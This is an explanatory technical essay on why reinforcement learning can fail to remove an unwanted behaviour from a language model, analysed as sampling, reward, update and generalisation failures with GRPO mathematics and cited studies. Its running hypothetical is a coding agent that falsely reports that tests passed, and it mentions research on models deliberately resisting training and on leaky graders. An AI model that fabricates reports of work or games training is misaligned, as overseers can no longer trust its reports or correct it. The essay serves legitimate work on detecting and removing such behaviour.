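# Why sampling, reward, update and generalisation failures look alike when a behaviour survives reinforcement learning

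## What must happen for reinforcement learning to remove a behaviour?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring procedure gives the output a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. They use it to build skills such as mathematics and programming, and to get rid of habits such as flattering users, inventing references or reporting work that the model never did. A suitable reward can make such outputs rarer.

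Consider a hypothetical coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands in a software project. On short tasks, it runs the project's tests and reports the results correctly. On long tasks, after editing dozens of files, it often ends by reporting that all tests pass, although its command log contains no test run. This false report is the *target behaviour*, the behaviour that the developers want training to remove. Its *trigger*, meaning the features of an input that bring the behaviour out, is the length of the task. The developers train the agent with reinforcement learning, but it still reports passing tests that it never ran. Any of several different faults could explain this, and identifying them requires following the training step by step.

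### The training loop

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the basic cycle. The training program takes a prompt from a dataset, the model generates a completion, a grader scores it, and an optimiser slightly adjusts the model's parameters based on the score. The cycle then repeats with the updated model, often for thousands of batches. A *rollout* is one complete response or episode. For the coding agent, it includes every command, every edit and the closing message. The grader may be a reward model (a second network that predicts how people would rate the output) or an ordinary program, such as a test suite.

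Rollouts from the same prompt differ because the training program picks each token, a word or part of one, at random. It does so using the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token. Training works on the resulting differences between rollouts. For example, an agent given the same long task four times might invent its test results in three attempts and run the tests in the fourth.

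The rule that turns scores into changes is the *policy gradient*, "policy" being the usual name for the model under training. In Lambert's account it comes down to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the rollout and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability the model gives that rollout. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make $y$ more probable. The factor $A$ is the *advantage*, which is how much better the rollout scored than some baseline. The update makes the rollout more probable if $A$ is positive and less probable if it is negative.

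The baseline reduces the variance of the estimated update without biasing it. The probabilities of all possible rollouts must sum to one, so reinforcing every rollout equally has no effect on average. Subtracting the same number from all the rewards for a prompt therefore doesn't change the expected update, which depends only on the differences between those rewards.

Algorithms differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard choice, trains a further network to predict it. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped that network and introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each rollout against others from the same prompt. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ rollouts, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

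$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In the simplest form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), with a single reward at the end of the rollout, every token of rollout $i$ gets the same advantage. The update therefore applies the same multiplier to the coding agent's closing message and to an edit from the first minute of the episode. *DeepSeekMath* drew questions from a pool of about 144,000 and sampled 64 rollouts for each.

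An example from *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026), a practitioner's guide to monitoring, can be applied to the coding agent. Four rollouts earn rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0. Suppose the agent ran the tests only in the third. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the honest rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The update makes honest reporting more probable on that task. If all four rollouts earned 1, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for image-generating models that train with a form of GRPO, gives the general rule that a group whose rewards are all equal contributes no gradient, whatever the absolute reward. A group whose rewards differ is an *informative group*.

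Two mechanisms limit the update. *Clipping*, which GRPO takes from PPO, compares each token's probability under the current model with its probability under the model that produced the rollouts. Once that ratio has moved far enough from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, the token adds no further gradient. Lambert's *Lecture 4* gives the usual limit as 10 to 20 per cent. Clipping can act only if the algorithm takes more than one step on the same rollouts, because the two models are identical at the first step. The *KL penalty* discourages drift from a frozen reference model, usually a copy made before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* gave the penalty a weight of 0.04, but practice has since moved away from using it. The documentation for Hugging Face's open-source implementation, *GRPO Trainer*, lists a default weight of zero and cites several studies that found the penalty inessential.

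### A chain of five stages

*A Conceptual Framework for Reasoning about Exploration Hacking* (Brown, Kirch and colleagues, 2026) breaks the removal of a behaviour into five stages, each of which depends on the one before. It focuses mainly on models that resist training deliberately, but stresses that any stage can also fail through ordinary flaws in the setup. Applied to the coding agent, the stages are as follows.

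1. *Opportunity.* Training has to include inputs that contain the trigger. There must be long tasks in the batches.
2. *Deviation.* On some of those inputs the agent has to do something other than the target behaviour. It might run the tests, or admit that it did not.
3. *Reward change.* The deviation has to alter the reward.
4. *Update.* The algorithm has to turn the difference in reward into a change in the model's probabilities.
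5. *Generalisation.* The change has to extend beyond the particular tasks on which it was made.

A failure at any one stage is enough for the behaviour to survive, because each stage depends on the output of the one before. The update acts on advantages, advantages come from differences in reward, and only rollouts the model produced have rewards. A grader that catches every invented test report doesn't help if the agent invents them only on long tasks and training includes none. A large, well-aimed update does little if it changes the agent's reports in one kind of project and the customers work in another. The stages' effects roughly multiply, so if any one is near zero, the whole correction is too.

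The claim needs two qualifications. First, Brown and colleagues apply the chain only to direct correction, in which training rewards rollouts without the behaviour and penalises rollouts with it. Training can also remove a behaviour indirectly. For example, rewarding accurate reporting on short tasks might make the agent report more accurately on long tasks it never saw in training. Brown and colleagues set this route aside as harder to analyse, so when a link in the chain fails, the behaviour can survive, but a side effect of training may still remove it. Second, the requirement at the second stage depends on the algorithm. PPO and GRPO need rollouts both with and without the behaviour, but the older and simpler algorithm REINFORCE, when used without a baseline, can make a penalised behaviour less likely even if every rollout shows it.

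### Four kinds of failure

Opportunity and deviation both concern which rollouts training collects, so we can group them as sampling. That leaves four places where the correction can fail: sampling, reward, update and generalisation.

A *sampling failure* occurs when the trigger rarely appears in training, or when it does appear but the model rarely varies between the target behaviour and an alternative. Suppose the developers train the agent on small bug fixes because these take little compute. The agent tests its work properly on nearly all of them, so the grader has almost no false reports to penalise. Adding long tasks would not help if the agent ended every one with the same false report, since GRPO would have no alternative to compare it with.

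In a *reward failure*, the rollouts vary as they should, but the reward does not reliably score the target behaviour below its alternatives. The *reward gap* is the mean reward without the target behaviour minus the mean reward with it, on comparable inputs. Suppose the grader runs a hidden test suite on the agent's finished code and ignores the closing message. If the code is equally good, an invented test report and a real one earn the same reward, so the gap is zero. A grader that rewards confident summaries could make the gap negative, and training would then strengthen the behaviour. Brown and colleagues summarise this stage as the covariance between the reward and the tendency to perform the behaviour. When that covariance is small, for whatever reason, training is very unlikely to correct the behaviour.

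In an *update failure*, the reward difference is real, but the model's probabilities do not change on the inputs where it occurred. Suppose the grader now checks the command log and marks down every false report, but the developers have also set a heavy KL penalty. The reference model is the agent before training, which already made false reports. Each step towards honest reporting moves the agent further from the reference and raises the penalty, so the agent settles close to where it started. Long episodes can also cause an update failure, because a single score after several hundred actions gives the algorithm little information about which actions earned it.

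In a *generalisation failure*, the first four stages work, and the behaviour becomes less common in the situations that training covered but persists in others that matter. If all the training projects were in Python, false reports might become rare on long Python tasks but continue at the old rate in customers' Java projects. The behaviour declines on the training tasks in a generalisation failure, but not in an update failure.

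### What the training dashboard shows

Training software records a set of numbers, called *telemetry*, at each step and plots them as curves on a dashboard. Libraries differ in what they log. Hugging Face's trainer logs rewards, entropy and, under some settings, KL divergence. The list in *Training Metrics* for RLinf, another open-source library, also includes the gradient norm. Developers usually add a score from a separate evaluation.

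| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Mean reward | The average reward over all rollouts in the batch |
| Reward spread | The standard deviation of those rewards |
| Gradient norm | The length of the gradient vector, a single figure for how strongly the batch pushes on the parameters as a whole |
| Entropy | The average uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions in the text it generated |
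| KL divergence | How far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of another version of the model |
| Evaluation score | Performance on a fixed set of tasks that the updates do not use |

If the reward has several components, such as one for correct code and one for tidy formatting, the mean reward in Hugging Face's trainer is the average of their weighted sum. The trainer also logs each component separately. Reward spread can be measured over a whole batch or within a single group. The trainer's main figure for spread covers the whole batch, so it includes differences between easy and hard prompts as well as differences between rollouts from the same prompt. The trainer also reports the share of samples whose group had no spread.

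Entropy falls as the model's outputs become more predictable. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one next token and highest when it spreads the probability evenly over all possible tokens. The logged value is an average over every token of every rollout in the batch, so the coding agent's closing message contributes very little to it.

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero only when they are identical. Libraries differ in which two models they compare. Hugging Face compares the current model with the reference model, but logs the result only if the KL penalty is on, and it is off by default. RLinf logs an approximate divergence between the old and new policies, which measures how far the model has just moved. The reference model can also change during training. In the iterative version of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* describes, each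 new round makes the current model the reference, so the divergence from the reference no longer measures how far the model has moved from its starting point.

Unlike the rest, the evaluation score comes from tasks outside the training data, and the developers choose how far outside. *DeepSeekMath* reports results on both near and distant tasks. Its reinforcement learning used only questions related to two English benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and the team deliberately left out its other questions to see the effect on benchmarks without training data. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH. It also rose on two Chinese benchmarks, from 73.2 to 79.6 per cent and from 84.6 to 88.8 per cent. These gains show that improvement in a skill can carry over to more distant tasks, but the removal of a habit may not. For the coding agent, the obvious evaluation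 would be the share of unseen programming tasks that it solves. That share reflects a false test report only if the scoring procedure compares the agent's closing message with the command log.

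## Why can four different failures produce the same curve?

Suppose the developers start comparing the agent's closing messages with its command logs, and plot the share of long tasks that end in a false test report. The share falls during training, but about ten times more slowly than they had hoped. A fault at any of the four stages could produce this slow curve, so the curve alone can't identify which stage is at fault. A few lines of algebra show why, and what determines how fast the share falls.

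### How far one update moves a behaviour

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent makes a false report on a long task. The algebra is simpler in terms of the *log-odds*,

$$z=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which are zero when $p$ is 0.5, positive when the behaviour is more likely than not and negative when it is less likely. For now, assume that a single number $z$ fixes the behaviour on every triggered input, and that training adjusts $z$ directly.

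Let $R_0$ be the mean reward on long tasks without a false report, and $d$ the reward gap, so that the mean reward with a false report is $R_0-d$. The average over all rollouts on long tasks is then

$$(1-p)R_0+p(R_0-d)=R_0-p\,d.$$

The policy gradient moves $z$ in proportion to the slope of this average. When $z$ rises, $p$ rises at the rate $p(1-p)$, so the reward falls at the rate $d\,p(1-p)$. But the algorithm averages its gradient over the whole batch, and only a share $s$ of the inputs contain the trigger, so the batch gradient contains only $s$ times this amount. Multiplying by the step size $\eta$ gives the change from one update:

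$$\Delta z\approx-\eta\,s\,d\,p(1-p).$$

In a new situation, such as the customers' Java projects, the log-odds move by some fraction $\tau$ of the change in training. This is the *transfer fraction*:

$$\Delta z_{\text{new}}\approx-\tau\,\eta\,s\,d\,p(1-p).$$

All four stages appear in the product. Sampling determines $s$ and $p(1-p)$, the reward determines $d$, the update determines $\eta$, and generalisation determines $\tau$.

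The factor $p(1-p)$ also appears without the one-parameter assumption. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, derived it for networks of any size when a program marks each answer right or wrong. If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability $q$, the policy gradient equals $q(1-q)$ times what they call the gradient gap, which is the average direction that makes correct answers more probable minus the average direction that makes wrong ones more probable. They also proved that the error in a first-order estimate of the change in log-odds shrinks with the square of the step size, so the estimate is good when steps are small. For a real network, $\eta$ is therefore the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient gap, which is why it can be as large as 4 although learning rates are far below 1.

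The factor is largest, at 0.25, when $p$ is 0.5, and shrinks towards zero as the behaviour becomes universal or rare. *Learning on the Job* (2025) concludes that a model learns most from training questions it currently gets right half the time. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, point out that the signal also fades during a run, as the model comes to get each prompt nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

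In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) traced the factor to the way reinforcement learning collects its data. They studied a problem small enough to solve exactly, with two situations and two possible actions in each. If $u$ is the probability of the right action, reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs changes the log-odds of that action in proportion to $u(1-u)$, while supervised training on the right action changes them in proportion to $1-u$. The extra $u$ arises because a model that rarely takes the right action rarely produces an example to reinforce. If the coding agent made false reports on 97.4 per cent of long tasks, supervised training on honest reports would change the log-odds of an honest report about 39 times as much per step as reinforcement learning with a reward gap of 1 and the same step size.

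The transfer fraction has a similar derivation. Updates made in one situation affect another because both depend on the same parameters. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, calculated how a small update that raises the success rate on one prompt changes the success rate on another. To a first approximation, the change is the step size times the inner product of the two prompts' gradients. The same expansion in log-odds gives

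$$\tau=\frac{\nabla z_{\text{new}}\cdot\nabla z}{\nabla z\cdot\nabla z}.$$

If $\tau$ is 1, the whole correction carries over, and if it is 0, none of it does. If $\tau$ is negative, correcting the behaviour in training makes it more common elsewhere. In the toy problem that Schaul and colleagues solved, the two situations call for opposite actions but share one parameter, and $\tau$ is −0.5. A gain of one unit of log-odds in one situation therefore causes a loss of half a unit in the other.

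### Four runs, one slow decline

Knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 does not tell you whether they are 3 and 4 or 2 and 6. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if different values of its parameters always lead to different data, and a product of unknown factors fails that test. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a guide for biologists who fit equations to experiments, gives the example of the curve $\theta_1\exp(\theta_2x+\theta_3)$. Raising either $\theta_1$ or $\theta_3$ multiplies the whole curve by a constant, so even unlimited, noise-free data can determine only the combination $\theta_1e^{\theta_3}$. The remedy is to change the experiment or measure something else. The problem is common in the natural sciences. *Parameter identifiability and identifiable combinations in generalized Hodgkin-Huxley models* (2015) analyses models of nerve cells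 in which measurements can determine the product of a conductance and a gating constant but neither number separately.

The coding agent has the same problem. Take a run with a step size of 4, a trigger in one input out of ten, a reward gap of 1 and $p=0.5$. The first update changes the log-odds by $-4\times0.1\times1\times0.25=-0.1$, which lowers false reports from 50 to about 47.5 per cent. If everything carries over, the same happens in the customers' projects. Now cut one factor at a time to a tenth of its value:

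| Run | What differs | First change in log-odds, training situations | First change in log-odds, new situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Nothing | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Weak sampling | Trigger in 1 input out of 100 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Weak reward | Reward gap of 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Weak update | Step size of 0.4 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Weak generalisation | Transfer fraction of 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.01 |

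Developers who measure only the new situation see the same first step in all four weakened runs. All four changes are plausible. A gap of 0.1, for instance, can arise even if nobody designed the reward badly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that a grader's errors scale the learning signal by its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. A grader that accepts 90 per cent of honest reports and 80 per cent of false ones therefore reduces a gap of 1 to 0.1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that, if the reward remains informative, such noise mostly slows training and leaves the end point unchanged, as a small step size would.

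The runs with weak sampling, weak reward and a weak update stay tied after the first step because each weakness makes every update a tenth as large. If the formula holds throughout, false reports in all three runs fall from 50 per cent to 28 per cent after 100 updates and to 10 per cent after about 330. The reference run reaches 10 per cent after about 33.

The run with weak generalisation eventually follows a different path. After 100 updates, the rate of false reports in training is down to about 3 per cent, so $p(1-p)$ is tiny there and little further correction remains to carry over. In the new situation the rate has fallen only to 41 per cent, and the curve is flattening. This shape distinguishes the run from the others in principle, but the developers do not know the transfer fraction, and a fraction of just over a quarter would also give 28 per cent after 100 updates. They would have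 to tell the runs apart by the curvature over those 100 updates, using noisy measurements. A change of 0.01 in log-odds lowers the rate of false reports from 50 to 49.75 per cent, and even with 40,000 rollouts the standard error of the measured rate is as large as that difference.

It is much better to measure something else as well, as Preston and colleagues recommend. Suppose the developers also plot false reports on long tasks of the kind used in training. With weak generalisation, this second curve falls at full speed while the curve for the customers' projects lags behind. In the other weakened runs, both curves fall slowly together. The second curve therefore distinguishes the generalisation failure from the other three, provided that the developers don't rely on the reward to detect false reports, since a faulty reward would distort the curve. To tell the sampling, reward and update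 failures apart, the developers need to measure the individual factors, for example by counting the long tasks in each batch.

The remaining factor, $p(1-p)$, is a tenth of its reference value when the agent makes false reports on 97.4 per cent of long tasks, and the first change in log-odds is again −0.01. This sampling failure is easier to recognise because the developers can read $p$ off the curve. Its curve also differs later in the run. With the other factors at their reference values, the rate takes roughly 115 updates to fall to 50 per cent but only about 33 more to reach 10 per cent. Someone who stopped the run after 50 updates might wrongly blame the reward or the step size.

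### Why batch averages can look healthy

When few inputs trigger a behaviour, training corrects it only weakly, and the behaviour has little effect on the mean reward. Suppose one input in ten is a long task, and false reports on half of these tasks hold their mean reward at 0.5. If the mean reward on the other inputs is 0.6, the batch mean is 0.59. If training raises the reward on the other inputs to 0.8 but leaves the false reports untouched, the batch mean rises to 0.77. If training also eliminates every false report, it rises to 0.82. Both curves climb steadily and look encouraging, and only someone who knew in advance where the curve should end could spot the shortfall. If the trigger appeared in one input out of a hundred, the difference would be 0.005, which ordinary fluctuations between batches would easily hide.

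The gradient norm is even less sensitive. Suppose the long tasks and the other inputs produce average gradients of equal length, at right angles to each other. The norm for the batch, as a fraction of that length, is $\sqrt{0.9^2+0.1^2}\approx0.906$. If the correction on long tasks disappears entirely, the norm falls to 0.9, a drop of 0.6 per cent.

It is realistic to assume that the gradients for unrelated tasks are at right angles. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) tracked the cosine between the gradients for mathematics and question answering during joint training, and it stayed close to zero throughout. Performance in mathematics still dropped later, so an interaction between the two tasks did not show up in a statistic computed over the whole model.

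Gradients from different tasks often differ in length. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, used GRPO to train three small models on mixtures of tasks sampled with equal probability. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient norm for programming reached 15 times that for mathematics problems. In a mixture of three mathematical tasks, the squared norm for simple arithmetic reached 33 times that of the others, which makes its gradient about 5.7 times as long. Despite these large gradients, arithmetic improved least of the three in the second half of training, and programming had one of the smallest gains in its mixture. When the team sampled tasks in proportion to their gradients, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. A high gradient norm therefore doesn't show that the behaviour of interest is receiving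 any correction, since a single unrelated task can account for most of the norm.

Averages can be just as misleading about the grader. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 250 training tasks for wrong programs that earned a reward because the tests were too weak. These errors were heavily concentrated in a small share of the tasks, with a Gini coefficient (a measure of unevenness that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.79. Repairing the test suites of the worst 18 tasks would remove about half of the errors. If long tasks made up 2 per cent of a batch, a grader could therefore be right on the other 98 per cent and still have no reward gap on the long tasks.

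*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which the metrics looked healthy but the target behaviour barely changed. The team used GRPO to reduce harmful answers from VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model. During training, a system prompt instructed the model to refuse harmful requests. The tests omitted this prompt because users of an open model may not supply one. The training reward averaged about 0.85, the gradient norm was around 1.5, and the team judged the optimisation stable. Yet on 200 unseen prompts with eight responses each, the share of unsafe responses only fell from 15.44 to 15.25 per cent, well within the margin of error. Training may have affected the model's mathematical ability, as it solved 176 of 200 problems, compared with 186 before, but that drop was just short of statistical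 significance.

Several factors in the product could explain this result. The system prompt may have led the model to refuse a harmful request in all eight responses, leaving few groups with differing rewards to learn from. Latif and colleagues suggest this is why the model learned nothing in an earlier run with only 30 prompts, but they did not report how many groups had identical rewards. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 may have limited the update. Or the model may have become safer only when the system prompt was present. The reward on 40 validation prompts, measured with the system prompt in place, rose from 0.845 at step 50 to 0.906 at step 150 and then fell to 0.817 at step 300, which is too unsteady to show which explanation is right. A faulty reward looks less likely, because the team's own method, which tries random changes to the parameters and keeps the model close to its starting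 point, cut unsafe responses to 9.94 per cent with the same reward and system prompt. But that run differed from the GRPO run in more than one way, and the team trained only one model with each method.

### Where the formula breaks down

The assumption of a single log-odds parameter is the crudest part of the model. Suppose that half of the long tasks always produce a false report and the other half never do. The overall rate is 50 per cent, so the formula predicts the fastest possible correction, but $p(1-p)$ is zero on every individual task and there is nothing to learn from. Using the formula safely means calculating $p(1-p)$ for each prompt and then averaging. *SimHack* (2026) simulates reinforcement learning to predict when a model will start to exploit its reward. Instead of using a single parameter, it gives every prompt its own behavioural state and learns from data how strongly outcomes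 on some prompts shift the states of others.

The formula is also most reliable early in training, because the network's gradients change direction over a long run and the transfer fraction $\tau$ may change with them. However, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites Ren and Sutherland's finding that the relative influence of one training input on others stays roughly stable during language model fine-tuning. That supports treating $\tau$ as constant over a few hundred updates, but not over a whole training programme with changing data.

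Finally, the factors are not independent. Adding more long tasks raises $s$, but it may also lower $d$ if the grader is less accurate on long tasks than on medium ones. GRPO's division by the spread of rewards can cancel part or all of a change in the gap. The formula also leaves out how the rest of the batch affects the behaviour. Schaul and colleagues found that this effect can outweigh the correction in the toy problem. If $u(1-u)$ in one of its two situations is less than half that in the other, training on both together makes performance in the first situation worse, even though the reward there is correct and the update is working as designed.

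## When there is almost no gradient, is sampling, the reward or the update at fault?

The formula $-\eta\,s\,d\,p(1-p)$ describes an average over a very large number of rollouts. A real training step collects a limited number, and in GRPO a prompt contributes to the correction only if the rewards in its group differ. When long tasks produce almost no gradient, the coding agent may be giving the same kind of report every time, or it may be varying its reports while the grader scores them all alike. False reports can also persist if the rewards differ as they should but the correction doesn't reach the model that writes the next rollouts.

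### How often a group contains both kinds of report

Suppose each rollout on a long task ends in a false report with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $g$ rollouts in a group then contain a false report with probability $p^g$, and none does with probability $(1-p)^g$. The chance that the group contains only one kind of report is

$$P(\text{one kind only})=p^g+(1-p)^g.$$

If the probability of a false report is $p=0.5$ and groups have 16 samples, the chance that a group's reports are all false or none false is about 3 in 100,000. With $p=0.001$ it is 98.4 per cent, and only 1.6 per cent of groups contain a false report. If each training step uses 512 prompts and 1 per cent of them are long tasks, there are about five long-task groups per step, and one containing a false report appears about once every 12 steps. The other steps do nothing directly to discourage false reports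 on long tasks. A rate of 0.1 per cent can still matter, since an agent that handles a million long tasks would make about a thousand false reports.

GRPO partly compensates for the rarity of false reports when one is sampled. If honest reports earn 1 and false ones 0, a single false report in a group of 16 gets an advantage of −3.87 (−√15) and each honest one gets +0.26. Dividing by the small standard deviation gives this group about four times the effect it would have if GRPO only subtracted the mean. But the average correction is still proportional to $p$. Larger groups also don't reduce the number of samples needed to find a false report. For small $p$, the chance that a group of $g$ reports contains a false one is about $gp$, so doubling the group size helps about as much as doubling the number of long tasks.

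Swapping $p$ and $1-p$ doesn't change the formula's result. An agent that makes false reports on 99.9 per cent of long tasks produces an honest one in only 1.6 per cent of groups, so training gets almost no gradient, just as when the behaviour is rare. At 97.4 per cent, about a third of the groups still contain an honest report, so the chance falls steeply as the rate nears 100 per cent. As with $p(1-p)$, the developers should calculate this chance for each task before averaging.

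### Why a small reward spread means a small gradient

Uniform groups might look like a quirk of GRPO that a large enough sample would cure. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the difficulty goes deeper. Let $V(x)$ be the model's expected reward on prompt $x$, with rewards between −1 and 1. Then

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V(x)\rVert\;\le\;6\,L\,\gamma\,\big(\text{reward standard deviation on }x\big)^{2/3},$$

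where $L$ is the maximum output length in tokens and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's scores for the next token respond to its parameters. The standard deviation covers the outputs that the model itself would produce. If it shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the bound shrinks by a factor of 100, whatever the mean reward. A model can therefore have almost no gradient on a prompt where it does very badly.

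The simple formula from the last section behaves the same way. When the reward depends only on the report, its standard deviation is $d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the slope $d\,p(1-p)$ is at most half of that. The theorem covers any network and any bounded reward. It guarantees a small gradient when the reward's standard deviation is small, but it doesn't guarantee a large gradient when the standard deviation is large, because the variation may come from something other than the target behaviour.

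The theorem concerns the exact gradient, so it holds however many rollouts are collected. Razin and colleagues checked this on classification problems small enough that they could compute the gradient without sampling. During pretraining, they taught the models several labels for each input, but for some inputs they left out the label that would later earn the reward. On those inputs, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training reached one quickly. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as one over the square of the initial reward spread. The time supervised training needs grows only with the logarithm of one over the spread.

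Adam, the standard optimiser, rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size, but only after the training program has averaged all the prompts into one gradient. If long tasks contribute a hundredth as much as the other inputs before rescaling, they contribute a hundredth as much afterwards. A higher learning rate doesn't change that proportion either. Razin and colleagues used Adam throughout, and on a dataset of questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached a mean training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and an entropy bonus all gave lower rewards. Supervised training beforehand raised the reward to 0.54, and 40 per cent of the usual supervised steps on only 1 per cent of the inputs recovered 96 per cent of that reward. The models, GPT-2 and T5-base, were small by present standards. Too much supervised training can also leave a starting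 model whose outputs vary too little.

For the coding agent, the remedy would be a small set of long tasks with honest reports, enough that the agent reports honestly often enough for reinforcement learning to reward it. This remedy suits cases where false reporting is nearly universal. When false reports are rare, the agent can already report honestly, and training lacks examples of false reports to penalise.

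### How many prompts give no signal, and what reallocation changes

Measurements from 2026 suggest that uniform groups are common in ordinary training. Liu, Qian and colleagues trained two small models to call external tools and found that only about 20 per cent of prompts produced differing rewards (*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, 2026). Zhang, Han and colleagues found that prompts on which every rollout failed alone made up more than 35 per cent in two runs on mathematics (*Train Less, Learn More*, 2026). The problem need not fade as the model improves. In *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used groups of eight, the share of training steps with no difference in reward within groups rose from 53.6 per cent early in a run to 61.8 per cent late in it.

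Developers can respond by moving rollouts to prompts that have not yet produced a success. Zhang and colleagues first sampled eight rollouts per prompt, half of a budget of 16. Prompts with no success then received two more at a time until one succeeded or the budget ran out. This raised the share of prompts with at least one success by 26 per cent, and together with discarding surplus failures it cut training compute by about 48 per cent. For groups whose rollouts still all succeeded or all failed, they replaced the observed success rate with an estimate that is never exactly 0 or 1. Eight failures out of eight then count as a success rate of 10 per cent, so every rollout gets a negative advantage. In the one-parameter model of the last section, the resulting push is proportional to $1-p$, so it is weakest when the behaviour is most probable.

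Liu and colleagues skipped prompts that the model had recently answered correctly in every rollout, because it usually did so again in the next pass through the data. Through most of training, this happened more than 80 per cent of the time for single requests and 90 per cent for conversations. They also updated the model only on the rollouts with the most contrasting rewards. With both changes, training reached the same performance 1.7 times faster on single requests and 2.6 times faster on conversations.

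Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, ran a few pilot rollouts on three times as many prompts as they needed, then used the remaining rollouts on prompts with mixed results. At 64 or 128 rollouts per prompt, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many rollouts as this method to reach the same accuracy. At 16 per prompt, it needed only 1 to 1.4 times as many, because the pilot rollouts make up a larger share of the total. For example, eight pilot rollouts on each of three prompts, plus eight more on the one selected, add up to 32, twice the 16 that GRPO would use.

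All three methods aim to teach a skill, so the rare event is a success. When the aim is to remove a rare habit, the rare event is a failure, and some of the ways these methods save compute would make the habit harder to remove. If the coding agent reports honestly on a long task 999 times in 1,000, the task looks solved. The filter of Liu and colleagues would skip it after a single all-correct pass, and Kim and colleagues drop prompts with a pilot success rate above 75 per cent. Both rules would cut the number of long tasks in training while the agent still made false reports on them. A developer who wants to remove the habit would need to give extra rollouts to triggered prompts that have shown no failure yet. At $p=0.001$, finding one false report takes 1,000 rollouts on average, so it may take less compute to look for tasks on which the agent makes false reports more often.

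### Did the behaviour vary, or did the reward ignore it?

Everything so far assumes that the reward depends on the report. If it does not, a group can contain eight honest reports and eight false ones and still have identical rewards. The measure of reward spread would be zero in both cases, but more rollouts would help only in the first. To separate them, the developers need to label the behaviour independently of the reward, for instance by comparing each stored closing message with its command log. Each group then falls into one of four cells:

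| Reports within the group | Rewards differ | Rewards are identical |
|---|---|---|
| Some false, some honest | Training has a difference to work with. If honest reports score higher and the false ones still persist on these tasks, suspect the update | Reward failure: the grader scores false and honest reports alike |
| All of one kind | Sampling failure that the telemetry hides: the update reinforces something else, such as better code | Sampling failure: these groups contain no evidence about the reward |

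The bottom-left cell is the easiest to misread. Suppose the grader runs a hidden test suite and the agent's code passes in half of the rollouts, but every rollout ends in a false report. The group counts as informative, the gradient is substantial and the agent becomes a better programmer, but this doesn't reduce false reports.

In the top-left cell, the developers still have to check which kind of report scores higher, because random grading errors can also make rewards differ. In the bottom-right cell, a perfect grader and one that can't tell the kinds of report apart produce exactly the same data, so even many such groups give no reason to trust or blame the reward.

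A coarse reward can miss differences between attempts. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied mathematics training that rewards only a correct final answer. On a hard problem, two attempts with wrong final answers both score zero, even if one completed most of the preparatory steps and the other completed none. *SCOPE-RL* broke such problems into a chain of sub-questions with checkable answers. Half of the reward depended on how many sub-questions the model answered correctly before its first mistake, and the model earned the other half only if every answer was right. With four sub-questions, an attempt that got the first two right and then failed would earn 0.25 instead of 0.

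With this change, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.9 per cent accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 55.8 per cent for GRPO with the final-answer reward. The finer reward may not explain the whole gain, because the model also saw the sub-questions in its prompts during training, and these can guide it towards a solution.

The second stage of *SCOPE-RL* is closer to removing a habit. A final-answer reward gives a concise correct solution and a rambling one the same score, and under that reward the average response grew from 5,727 to 6,936 tokens. *SCOPE-RL* then added a score for the quality of the reasoning steps, judged by another language model and given only to correct answers. Responses shrank from 6,948 tokens after the first stage to 5,815 after the second, and accuracy did not fall. The model had been able to write shorter solutions, but the original reward did not favour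 them.

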